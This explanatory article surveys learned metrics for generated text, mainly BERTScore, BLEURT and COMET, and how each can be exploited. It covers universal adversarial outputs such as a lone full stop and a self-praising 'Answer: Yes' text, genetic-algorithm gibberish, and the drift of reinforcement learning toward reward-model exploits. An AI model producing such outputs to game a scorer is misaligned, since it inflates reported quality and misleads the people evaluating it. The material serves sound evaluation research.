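# Matching, regression and generation-probability metrics for generated text, and how each can be exploited

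## What learned metrics do, and what it means to exploit one

A learned metric scores machine-written text using a trained neural language model. Researchers use such metrics to compare translation and summarisation systems because human ratings are slow and expensive, and developers increasingly use them to train the systems as well. The best-known ones (BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET and BARTScore) use the language model to compute scores in different ways, and each gives high scores to some bad text. Researchers disagree about whether which bad text scores highly depends more on how the metric computes its score or on its training data and underlying model.

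*BARTSCORE* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) calls the input text the source, the machine's output the hypothesis, and a human-written output for comparison the reference. In an example from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the source is the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the hypothesis is "I don't speak Spanish!" A correct translation, "We don't speak Italian", can serve as the reference. The hypothesis has "I" instead of "we" and names the wrong language, and the paper gives it an illustrative score of 25%. Some metrics score the hypothesis against the source alone, without a reference, which is called quality estimation.

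A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so tokens with similar meanings in similar contexts get similar lists. A generative model also gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and its logarithm is the text's log-probability. For example, a text of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 has a log-probability of about −3.0.

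### From shared words to trained models

BLEU (2002), for many years the standard score for translation, measures the share of the hypothesis's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes short outputs. ROUGE scores summaries in much the same way, but gives more weight to how much of the reference the summary covers. Both are quick to compute and need no training, but they depend on exact wording. For example, "I don't speak Spanish" is a wrong translation but shares two of its four words with the reference above, so it scores higher on word overlap than "None of us knows Italian", a good translation that shares only one of its five.

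Metrics that use embeddings can treat "knows" and "speak" as similar even though the words have few letters in common. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of how AI systems translate memes, reports that learned metrics such as COMET correlate better with human judgments than overlap scores do. It also cites a review of literary translation by language models, in which only one of the seven studies that reported both overlap scores and expert or reader judgments found broad agreement between them.

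### Four families, three paradigms

Yuan and colleagues sort automatic metrics by the task that scoring resembles. Matching metrics pair the tokens of the hypothesis and reference and average the similarity of the pairs. BERTScore compares embeddings, while BLEU and ROUGE, which belong to the same family, look for identical strings. Regression metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, add a layer on top of a language model and train it to predict the scores that human raters gave to earlier outputs. Ranking metrics also learn from human judgments, but they are trained only to score the better of two hypotheses higher. Generation metrics, such as BARTScore, use the log-probability of one text given another, for instance of the hypothesis given the source.

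The argument for generation was that the other families don't use the whole model. Pre-training teaches a language model to predict words, but BERTScore and BLEURT use only its internal features, not the layer that makes the predictions. Yuan and colleagues used that layer to score text. On this view, the families differ in their readout, the last step, which turns the model's internal state or its probabilities into a score.

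Ranking and regression metrics differ in their training objective, but once trained, both use a learned layer to map a hypothesis to one number. COMET appears under both headings in the taxonomy because its developers can tune it on ratings or on rankings. It makes sense to treat both as regression, which leaves matching, regression and generation probability as the three paradigms.

An LLM judge is a newer kind of scorer that fits none of the three categories neatly. It is a general-purpose large language model that receives the source, the hypothesis and some instructions, and writes a score as text. It needs no reference and no training on ratings.

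### How researchers validate a metric

The usual test of a metric is how well its scores agree with human judgments. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly competition for metrics. The 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. For 14 of the pairs, human annotators marked errors and then rated the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, with 0 labeled "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". For the other two, annotators only marked errors, and the score was calculated from those marks, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

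Lavie and colleagues then compared the metrics with these ratings at two levels. For segments, or short passages, they checked whether the metric ranked two translations of the same source in the same order as the annotator. For systems, they averaged over all passages and checked whether the metric and the annotators agreed on which system was better and how certain that result was. Other studies use a plain correlation coefficient instead. BARTScore became known for achieving the best correlation in 16 of 22 test settings across translation, summarisation and generating text from data.

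The human scores used as the standard for metrics also vary between annotators. In *Hy-MT3*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points.

### Which metrics lead today

BERTScore dates from 2019, BLEURT from 2020 and BARTScore from 2021, so all three are old for this field, and LLM judges now lead. The table compares one or two scorers of each kind. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues and cover the 14 language pairs with references. The 2026 figures are official results that Zheng and colleagues reprint, and they cover the eight language pairs the organisers prioritised. The organisers changed the segment-level measure between the two years, so the figures are comparable only within a year.

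| Scorer | Kind | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | overlap of letter sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | matching | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | regression | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | regression, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
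| UvA-MT | generation probability, no reference | 0.466 | 0.464 | – | – |

The 2025 results surprised the organisers. LLM judges were best at comparing systems, but on single segments YiSi-1 (an older matching metric), chrF and BERTScore outperformed every regression metric and every LLM. Lavie and colleagues suggest harder and longer source texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages as possible reasons. A year later the LLM judges led on segments as well, though their performance evidently depended a good deal on the choice of model. In Zheng and colleagues' table, an entry that used the older Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 across the system and segment levels, below chrF at 0.746, although they write that all LLM-based scorers clearly beat the conventional metrics.

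*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports similar results on the 2025 ratings. It describes a method that ranks a document's candidate translations by having an LLM compare them in pairs and adding up the wins. This method beat every metric that scores one translation at a time. On translations from English into Chinese and Russian, two versions of CometKiwi had rank correlations with the human scores of less than 0.07, which is close to no relation.

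Generation probability did worst in 2025, but the evidence is limited. UvA-MT used the average token likelihood under Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. It scored 0.466 at the system level, below the 0.509 of a control program that saw only the source and so could not tell systems apart. But UvA-MT was a single entry, it had no reference, and Gemma 3 12B had produced some of the translations being scored.

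The three paradigms are still used, although newer metrics have replaced the ones that made them known. MetricX-25, for example, is a regression metric that Google's researchers built on a Gemma model.

### Noise, blind spots and exploits

A metric can be wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. One is noise, which scatters scores around the true quality, too high for some passages and too low for others. Averaging over many passages removes most of it. To handle the rest, we need to know how large a gap between two systems' scores must be to matter. Lavie and colleagues found that, in the 2025 data, two systems have to differ by 3.0 BLEU points, or by 0.017 on COMET-22, for an 80% chance that human ratings also show a significant difference.

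A blind spot is a kind of error that does not lower a metric's score. Averaging over many texts does not help, because the error goes undetected in each one. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for blind spots by adding known errors to good human-written texts. A metric failed the test if the damaged texts scored no lower on average than the originals. One metric they tested was MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. Replacing ten consecutive tokens in each text with random ones cut the MAUVE score by 99.4% when the tokens were at the end of the text, but by only 1.3% when they were at the beginning. MAUVE takes its features from the last token, and its default model, GPT-2, attends mostly to nearby words. With RoBERTa instead of GPT-2, the score fell by about 96% in both positions.

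Blind spots also turn up in ordinary output. Some WMT25 systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, and annotators rated many of these translations as worthless. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer identified such catastrophic translations, using F1, which balances hits against false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, BERTScore 50%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%.

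An exploit is an output that a metric scores well above its real quality and that a person or procedure has found by design, search or training. Exploits often rely on a metric's blind spots, but an exploit can be worthless and still score above good human work, while an output that reveals a blind spot may still be useful. For example, if truncating a good summary doesn't lower its score, the metric has a blind spot, but the result is still most of a good summary.

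The extreme case is a universal adversarial output, a single fixed text that scores high whatever the source or reference. He et al. found one for UniEval, which scores summaries by asking a language model questions such as whether the summary is coherent and using the probability of the answer "yes". The text begins "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and continues with claims that it is relevant. Although it summarises nothing, it got an overall score of 0.905 across 100 news articles, against 0.864 for the human-written summaries. The ROUGE score, by contrast, fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

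### Why a good correlation is weak protection

A metric's correlation describes how it behaves on the outputs in the validation set, which come from systems built to translate well. Those outputs don't include paragraphs of self-praise, so the metric's score for such a paragraph doesn't affect its correlation.

Scoring errors are harder to detect in validation when they are rare, but a large search can still find them. If one candidate output in a thousand gets a wildly inflated score, a validation set of 200 outputs will contain no such case about 82% of the time, and a single case would hardly change the correlation coefficient. A search that keeps the highest scorer among 10,000 candidates will almost certainly find one and return it. Ordinary noise does far less damage under the same search. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean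 and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, so searching a hundred times as many candidates increases the largest error only modestly.

Sentinel-cand, another control program from WMT25, shows that a metric can do well in evaluation and still be easy to exploit. It is a regression model that rates the hypothesis without using the source or a reference. In the segment-level evaluation it scored 0.494, slightly above CometKiwi-22 and GPT-4.1. But it gives a sentence the same rating whatever the source, so any sentence it rates highly is a universal adversarial output.

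Correlation with human scores can miss some of a metric's weaknesses, so alongside its ranking by that measure, WMT (2026) runs a track in which participants called "Breakers" write examples meant to defeat the metrics. These challenge sets test metrics on a wider range of errors, but the Breakers write them before seeing any scores, whereas a search can query a metric thousands of times and adjust its examples in response.

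### Metrics as training signals

Systems now routinely search for outputs that score well on a metric. The mildest form of this search is re-ranking, in which a system produces many candidate translations and keeps the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that use re-ranking, and that the human evaluation will supersede it.

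In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs with high grades more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. A learned scorer in this role is called a reward model. Developers of chat assistants commonly train theirs on human choices between two answers, so these reward models are similar to the ranking metrics. Translation developers can use COMET as the reward model. If the model can reach an exploit in small steps that each raise the grade, training tends to lead it there, even if nobody was looking for the exploit.

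Lavie and colleagues found signs of this in the 2025 competition. They recalculated the system-level results using only translation systems that had very probably not been tuned on a metric, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of BLEU, chrF and BERTScore, which few developers now train against, changed by less than 0.01. Lavie and colleagues advise against judging a system by any metric used in its training. However, the remaining systems differ from the excluded ones in more than their tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. Sentinel-cand's agreement rose by 0.112, more than COMET-22's, though hardly anyone would train a translation system on a metric that ignores the source text. Regression metrics trained on similar ratings may share weaknesses, so that tuning a system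 on one inflates its scores on the others, or the remaining systems may be easier for such metrics to rank.

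## How matching metrics score a text, and what fools them

BERTScore is the best-known metric that matches embeddings. It is not trained on human ratings, so its errors must come from the language model that supplies the embeddings or from the arithmetic that turns them into a score. That arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it explains much of what fools the metric.

### From embeddings to a score

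*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) passes the hypothesis and the reference separately through a language model to get an embedding for each token. The default model for English is RoBERTa-large, and the software takes the embeddings from layer 17 of 24. The metric then computes the cosine similarity between every hypothesis token and every reference token, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

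Greedy matching then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if other tokens are already paired with it. Precision is the average of these best similarities over the hypothesis's tokens, so it falls when the hypothesis contains material that the reference lacks. Recall is the average over the reference's tokens, so it falls when the hypothesis leaves something out. F1, the usual final score, is the harmonic mean of the two.

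BERTScore is still in use. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), for example, evaluates generated text with it and gives the formulas in this form, where the hypothesis has m tokens, the reference has n, and s_ij is the similarity between hypothesis token i and reference token j:

Precision: P = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j s_ij

Recall: R = (1/n) × Σ_j max_i s_ij

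F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian" and a system writes "I speak Spanish". The similarities below are made up but in the range RoBERTa-large typically produces. For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

| | We | don't | speak | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| **speak** | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| **Spanish** | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

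Precision is the average of the highest number in each row, (0.93 + 0.97 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.95. Recall is the average of the highest number in each column, (0.93 + 0.87 + 0.97 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.93. F1 is then 0.94. The hypothesis has the wrong person and the wrong language, and it lacks the negation, yet it scores close to the maximum. Omitting "don't" lowers recall by only 0.03 compared with a perfect match, because "don't" is matched to "speak" with a similarity of 0.87.

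Users can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token is its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "we" occurs in 20% of the references, "don't" in 5%, "speak" in 1% and "Italian" in 0.2%, the weights are about 1.6, 3.0, 4.6 and 6.2. Recall in the example then rises from 0.930 to 0.938, because the missing "don't" is fairly common and now counts for less. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weights sometimes helped a little in translation and sometimes not at all, and left them out of most of their experiments.

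Greedy matching ignores the position of words, but the embeddings depend on context, so word order still affects the score. To see how much, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which swapping words can change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one; guessing would score 0.5. BLEU fell from 0.707 on ordinary question pairs to 0.527 on the swapped ones. BERTScore fell less, from 0.761 to 0.685, but it still scored the false paraphrase higher almost a third of the time.

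*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) also compares embeddings, but replaces greedy matching with earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to move the weight of one text's tokens onto the other's. A token can split its weight among several partners but can't receive more than its own share, whereas in BERTScore any number of tokens can pick the same partner.

### A fixed ceiling and a high floor

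Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 can't either. To score close to 1, a hypothesis needs a near-perfect match for almost every token of one particular reference. This limits what an exploit can gain, and may help explain why BERTScore has been fairly stable as a training target.

Unrelated texts can get a high BERTScore. Scores can in principle go down to −1, but BERTScore's developers report that with RoBERTa-large they often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Even unrelated tokens have embeddings that point in roughly similar directions, and greedy matching takes the best of these similarities. In the forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, "who are you" and "look at the dogs" get an F1 of 0.875 with the default settings. The software's release notes, which PyUp reproduces, call the range "exceedingly small" and acknowledge that good and bad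 examples get very similar scores.

To spread the scores over a wider range, BERTScore's developers rescale them. They average the scores of randomly paired sentences to get a baseline b, then convert each score x to (x − b) / (1 − b), so that an unrelated pair scores around 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. In an example from the documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. On the original scale, an irrelevant sentence and an exact copy of the reference are therefore only about 0.17 apart.

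Rescaling, which Zhang and colleagues say is only for readability, can't change which of two texts scores higher. If the original scores are x and y and the baseline is b, the difference after rescaling is (x − y) / (1 − b), which has the same sign as x − y because b is less than 1. With a baseline of 0.831, every gap becomes about six times as wide, including the gap when a bad text outscores a better one. TorchMetrics' *BERT Score*, another implementation, leaves both rescaling and rare-word weights off by default.

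### A full stop that beats a good summary

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, looked for worthless texts that would outscore real summaries. The simplest they found was a single full stop, which averaged a BERTScore of about 0.892 against natural sentences with the default settings. SimCLS, the best of the six summarisation systems in their main comparison, averaged 0.8885 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

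They also give an example, scored from 0 to 100, using an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen's hopes of returning to the England team. SimCLS wrote a fluent and relevant summary that scored 85.56, while the full stop scored 88.47. On ROUGE, which depends on matching words, the summary scored 55.45 for single words and the full stop scored 0.

The formulas suggest an explanation. Suppose the reference summary has 50 tokens, three of them full stops. Let the similarity between the hypothesis's full stop and those in the reference be 0.98, and let its similarity to every other token be 0.81. These figures are illustrative, but they come out close to the average that Mu and Lim measured:

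- Precision is 0.98, because the hypothesis has only one token and that token has an almost perfect match.
- Recall is (3 × 0.98 + 47 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.82, because the other 47 tokens have to settle for the full stop.
- F1 is 2 × 0.98 × 0.82 / (0.98 + 0.82) = 0.893.

A real summary worded differently from the reference might have a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.85, for an F1 of 0.855. It covers more of the reference than the full stop does, but its recall is only 0.03 higher and its precision is 0.12 lower.

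This result depends on the high floor. F1 is a harmonic mean, so a low score on either precision or recall pulls it down. If unrelated tokens had a similarity of 0, the full stop's recall would be 0.06 and its F1 only 0.11. The floor keeps recall from falling low enough to reduce F1 much.

Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. With a baseline of 0.831, the scores in the Pietersen example become about 0.32 for the full stop and 0.15 for the summary, which only makes the full stop's lead look larger. The developers rescale F1 directly, with its own baseline, so the ranking stays the same. It could change only if the software rescaled precision and recall before combining them. In the illustrative calculation, the full stop's recall of 0.82 would then fall below zero and lower its F1.

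Weighting rare words more heavily does little to lower the precision of a text that is only a full stop, because a weighted average over one token equals that token's similarity unless its weight is exactly zero. MoverScore should give this text a lower score, since the full stop would have to spread its weight over every token in the reference.

According to the notes in Repro's *Zhang et al. (2020)*, the original code returns a recall above zero even when the text being scored is empty, and Repro's version sets the score to zero instead.

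How much the full stop gains depends on the task. Two good summaries of an article can choose different facts and different words, so even good systems score only moderately against a single reference. Translations of the same sentence are usually much more alike. BERTScore's developers report an average of 0.931 for German-to-English translations from the 2018 WMT data, well above the full stop's 0.892. The two scores come from different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the full stop would score lower than a typical translation.

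### Gibberish that fools three metrics at once

A full stop is easy to catch with ROUGE, so Mu and Lim built an attack that would also score well on ROUGE and on METEOR, an older overlap metric that accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. For BERTScore they used a long string of punctuation marks, symbols and control characters, which they expected to resemble almost any sentence, as the full stop does.

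A genetic algorithm found the string. This kind of search keeps the best candidates, combines them and makes random changes. Each round kept a population of ten strings and ran for up to 2,000 generations to raise the BERTScore against one reference summary. The next round started from the winning string and used the reference on which it had scored worst. About five rounds were enough, and each took less than two hours on a small rented computer without a graphics processor. The search needed only the scores, not access to the model's internals. In the Pietersen example, the string scored 87.00, which was lower than the full stop's score but higher than the real summary's.

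About three-quarters of the words in reference summaries also occur in the source article. One attack on ROUGE used a small model trained to predict which of an article's words would appear in its reference summary, and a simple rule that copied the longest runs of predicted words. The output contained fragments such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The", yet it beat the SimCLS summary on ROUGE and METEOR.

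The combined attack puts the gibberish before the broken sentences. BERTScore's language model reads at most 512 tokens, so if the gibberish is longer than that, the model never reads the sentences. ROUGE ignores the symbols and counts only the words. In the Pietersen example, the combined text had the same BERTScore as the gibberish alone and the same ROUGE scores as the broken sentences alone.

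Mu and Lim ran two versions of the rule on the 11,490 test articles. The standard version copies runs of at least three words, and the other differs only in lowering that minimum to two.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| Attack, runs of three | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
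| Attack, runs of two | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Mu and Lim's attack ranked second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART, when they averaged its ranks on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. On BERTScore alone, it beat three older summarisers but not the leading ones. One text can exploit the different weaknesses of all three metrics if each metric scores a different part of it.

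This attack is crude, and a check for long runs of symbols would stop it. Mu and Lim also tried two grammar-based checks on 100 articles. The attack scored worse than all six summarisers on a grammar-correction tool, but better than two of them when grammatical structure was compared with the reference. Mu and Lim expect a filter for ungrammatical text to push attackers towards fluent summaries with false statements, which are harder to detect and would need human evaluation.

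### Cutting a summary short and copying the article

The full stop works because precision doesn't depend on how much a text covers. When He and colleagues cut tokens off the end of good summaries, they found a milder version of the same problem. They took the original summary of each of 100 news articles as the hypothesis and compared it with ten other human-written summaries. As they cut more, recall fell, but precision rose enough that F1 didn't fall.

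Deleting a token raises an average whenever that token scores below the average. He et al. suspect that different summaries of an article tend to agree on the main news at the start and diverge later, so cutting off the end would remove the tokens with the worst matches. When they truncated single-sentence translations, every metric they tested gave lower scores, which they attributed to the similarity between the hypotheses and references. Summaries seem more vulnerable to this problem than translations, as they are with the full stop.

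Zhang and colleagues' results on image captions also suggest that precision is the weak part. They compared BERTScore with human judgments of 12 captioning systems. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, while precision had a correlation of −0.105 and F1 only 0.322. Giving rare words more weight raised recall's correlation to 0.917.

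It might seem better to use recall alone, but recall has the opposite weakness. Extra text gives the reference's tokens more possible partners, and recall has no penalty for the unmatched remainder. He and colleagues tested this by submitting the whole article as its own summary:

| Hypothesis | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary | 0.266 | 0.181 | 0.223 |
| Copy of the article | 0.332 | −0.177 | 0.065 |

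Copying the article raised recall above that of the human-written summary, but precision fell so far that F1 fell too. These scores appear to be rescaled, so the negative precision means the article's tokens matched the references worse than random sentences usually match each other. If the baseline is about 0.83, the drop in F1 from 0.223 to 0.065 would be only about 0.03 on the original scale.

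He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight than precision in F1. The extra weight would help against truncated summaries and, on the illustrative figures above, against the full stop. But too much weight on recall would let systems raise their scores by copying and padding, so anyone using BERTScore to train or select systems would also have to control output length.

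### Small edits

A text that exploits a metric can also be almost identical to the original. In a small experiment, He and colleagues used a program to repeatedly delete or replace a token in good translations, choosing the change that kept BERTScore highest. Scores from other metrics fell sharply, while BERTScore hardly changed. In one sentence, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. In others, changing "he" to "they" or "a" to "an" also raised it slightly.

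General rules based on these patterns, such as swapping pronouns, did not work across the whole dataset. BERTScore penalised a given swap in some sentences but not in others. A program therefore has to search for these edits sentence by sentence, whereas the full stop works almost everywhere.

Small edits can also lower a score too much. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for such edits in German-to-English translations submitted to WMT in 2012, 2017 and 2022. An edit succeeded if it lowered the metric by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less probable under GPT-2. They tried four search methods on BERTScore and two regression metrics, BLEURT and COMET. The table gives the percentage of translations for which each method succeeded, with the range across the three years.

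| Type of edit | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing, inserting or merging words, guided by a language model | 99 | 99–100 | 20–21 |
| Swapping words for similar ones | 71–76 | 75–80 | 12 |
| Deleting words | 38–44 | 31–34 | 50–53 |
| Changing characters | 7–11 | 7–12 | 10–18 |

These percentages overstate the problem, because the search could change the meaning of a sentence, and a worse translation should get a lower score. Huang and Baldwin therefore collected human ratings for 2,800 pairs of original and edited translations. Annotators saw both versions side by side with the changes highlighted, which should have made them more likely to exaggerate the differences. Even so, in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search method, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating. For example, when the search changed "a large pot" to "a large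 casserole", the COMET score fell by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by less than 1.

Huang and Baldwin also tested BERTScore without human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two texts, so it can measure how similar an edited translation is to the original translation. If it rates the two as nearly the same, it should also give them similar scores against the reference. Huang and Baldwin looked for edits that violated this, where the score fell by less than 0.3 standard deviations in the comparison with the original translation but by more than 0.4 against the reference.

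One translation read "There are a lot of Latin American ingredients in your Tempo and melody". Inserting "good" before "Latin American" lowered the score by 0.27 standard deviations in the comparison with the original, but by 0.40 in the comparison with the reference. Such cases were rare. The most successful method found them for 2.6% to 5.8% of translations, depending on the year, and changing characters never produced one. The example also barely meets the criteria, so the inconsistency seems real but small.

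The results for the three metrics don't group neatly by paradigm. BERTScore and BLEURT scores changed in much the same way under the four kinds of edit, though one metric matches embeddings and the other predicts human ratings. COMET is also a regression metric, but it was much less sensitive to replaced words and more sensitive to deleted ones. Unlike the other two, COMET also takes the source text as input, and the three metrics use different underlying models, so several explanations are possible. Because these edits lower scores, they provide little evidence about which bad outputs a metric will overrate.

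## How regression metrics score a text, and what fools them

BERTScore uses a hand-written formula, so anyone can work out why a full stop scores well. Developers of a regression metric choose a network and a set of human ratings, then fit the network's weights to those ratings. The metric can then respond to qualities that no simple rule captures. But the weights don't show how it will score an output unlike the ones people rated, so researchers have had to find its weak points by experiment.

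### BLEURT

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, an older relative of the RoBERTa model behind BERTScore. BERT reads the reference and the hypothesis together, not separately as in BERTScore, with a marker token in front. The marker's embedding, v, serves as a summary of the pair. A linear layer multiplies each number in v by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get the predicted rating ŷ:

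ŷ = W·v + b

Training adjusts W, b and the weights inside BERT to minimise the mean squared error, where y_i is the human rating of the i-th of N hypotheses:

Loss = (1/N) × Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)²

For example, a prediction of 0.5 for a translation that people rated 0.8 adds 0.09 to the sum.

Human ratings were scarce (only 5,360 for the experiment on the 2017 WMT data), so Sellam, Das and Parikh trained the model on automatically computed signals before training it on human ratings. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by masking words and having BERT fill the gaps, by translating passages into another language and back, and by deleting words. For each pair of original and altered passages, the model learned to predict nine signals, including the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the probability that one text is a back-translation of the other, and whether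 one text contradicts the other.

On the 2017 data, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.818, compared with 0.792 without the synthetic stage and 0.768 for BERTScore. BLEURT is trained partly to predict BERTScore, which may help explain why the two metrics reacted so similarly to Huang and Baldwin's edits.

Sellam and colleagues also described the main risk, which is that a metric trained on ratings may be unreliable on texts unlike those it was trained on. Translation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Sellam and colleagues considered metrics like BERTScore more robust to such changes, and intended the synthetic stage to narrow the gap.

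### COMET

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, added the source text. A multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, reads the source, the hypothesis and the reference separately. COMET averages the token embeddings of each text into one sentence embedding, which gives three lists of numbers: s, h and r. It then joins six lists into one:

x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists position by position, and |h − r| is the size of the difference at each position. For example, if h = (0.6, 0.2) and r = (0.5, 0.4), then h⊙r = (0.30, 0.08) and |h − r| = (0.1, 0.2). A small feed-forward network turns x into a score, and training again minimises the mean squared error against human judgments.

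The products and differences give the network measures of similarity, and training determines how much weight each one gets. Rei and colleagues left out the raw source embedding because adding it to one of their models improved agreement with human judgments in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those pairs. They reasoned that the most important information comes from the reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) later found that replacing the source with a wrong one changes COMET's scores only slightly.

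The 2020 paper also describes a ranking version, which has no final feed-forward network. It measures the distance d_s from the hypothesis to the source and the distance d_r to the reference, takes their harmonic mean D = 2·d_s·d_r / (d_s + d_r), and gives a score of 1 / (1 + D). Because it computes the score directly from distances, this version is closer to the matching metrics in that respect. Its formula has a visible flaw, since a copy of the source has d_s = 0, which makes D 0 and gives the copy the maximum score of 1. The versions in wide use, such as COMET-22, end in a learned regressor, so their flaws are harder to see.

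### What the ratings leave open

BERTScore's formula requires a high-scoring text to resemble the reference, but the formulas of BLEURT and COMET don't. In BLEURT's formula, W·v can be large for two texts with nothing in common, and even an exact copy of the reference isn't guaranteed a high score. Training constrains the score only for texts similar to the outputs that people rated.

A toy metric that scores translations as w_a × accuracy + w_f × fluency illustrates the problem. In its training data, good translations are both accurate and fluent, and bad ones are neither. The two features always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the human rating equals that value. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the ratings perfectly, including putting all the weight on accuracy or all of it on fluency.

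When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, gradient descent, the standard training method, chooses among them arbitrarily. In a linear model that starts with weights of zero, it finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Here that set gives accuracy and fluency a weight of 0.5 each, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting all the weight on one feature gives 1. An output with an accuracy of 0 and a fluency of 2, twice that of the best translation in the training data, then scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. It gets full marks even though it translates nothing.

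Perhaps no real text can be that fluent, but even with a fluency of 1, the worthless output would score 0.5 and beat a mediocre translation with 0.4 on both features. Systems trained to maximize BLEURT scores have learned to produce fixed sentences that score well for any source.

One more rated example would fix the toy metric. If people gave 0 to an output with an accuracy of 0 and a fluency of 1, w_f would have to be 0 and w_a 1. Real metrics are harder to fix because they have far more features. The vector in the larger BLEURT model has 1,024 numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them the ratings don't constrain.

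Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, produced a similar effect in COMET. They put the year of the data in front of every training translation. Average human ratings had risen from 0.721 for 2019 to 0.749 for 2021, so the year predicted quality to some degree. They then scored one set of test translations several times, changing only the year. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" in front, 0.749 with "2021", and 0.747 with "2023", a tag the model had never seen.

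Ordinary data has no such tags, but the style or subject of a text could have the same effect. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that someone might game COMET by making a biomedical translation look like news. They also showed that a score depends on which translations were in the training set. When they removed the worst-rated quarter of the English-to-German training data, the average score of the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. *XQ-MEval* (2026), which adds known errors to reference translations to compare metrics across languages, reports a related problem with the newer MetricX, whose range of scores differs markedly from one language to another.

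### Wrong numbers and names

A translation system usually looks for the most probable translation, with an approximate method called beam search. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead draws many translations from the system and keeps the one that agrees best with the rest, on the theory that a good translation has much in common with the alternatives. A metric u measures the agreement, and each sample in turn takes the place of the reference. For a source x, a set of candidates C and a set of comparison translations S, the method picks

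y* = the h_i in C that maximises (1/|S|) × Σ_j u(x, h_i, h_j)

In practice C and S are often the same samples. The procedure is a form of re-ranking, and it tends to select texts with errors that the metric penalises too little.

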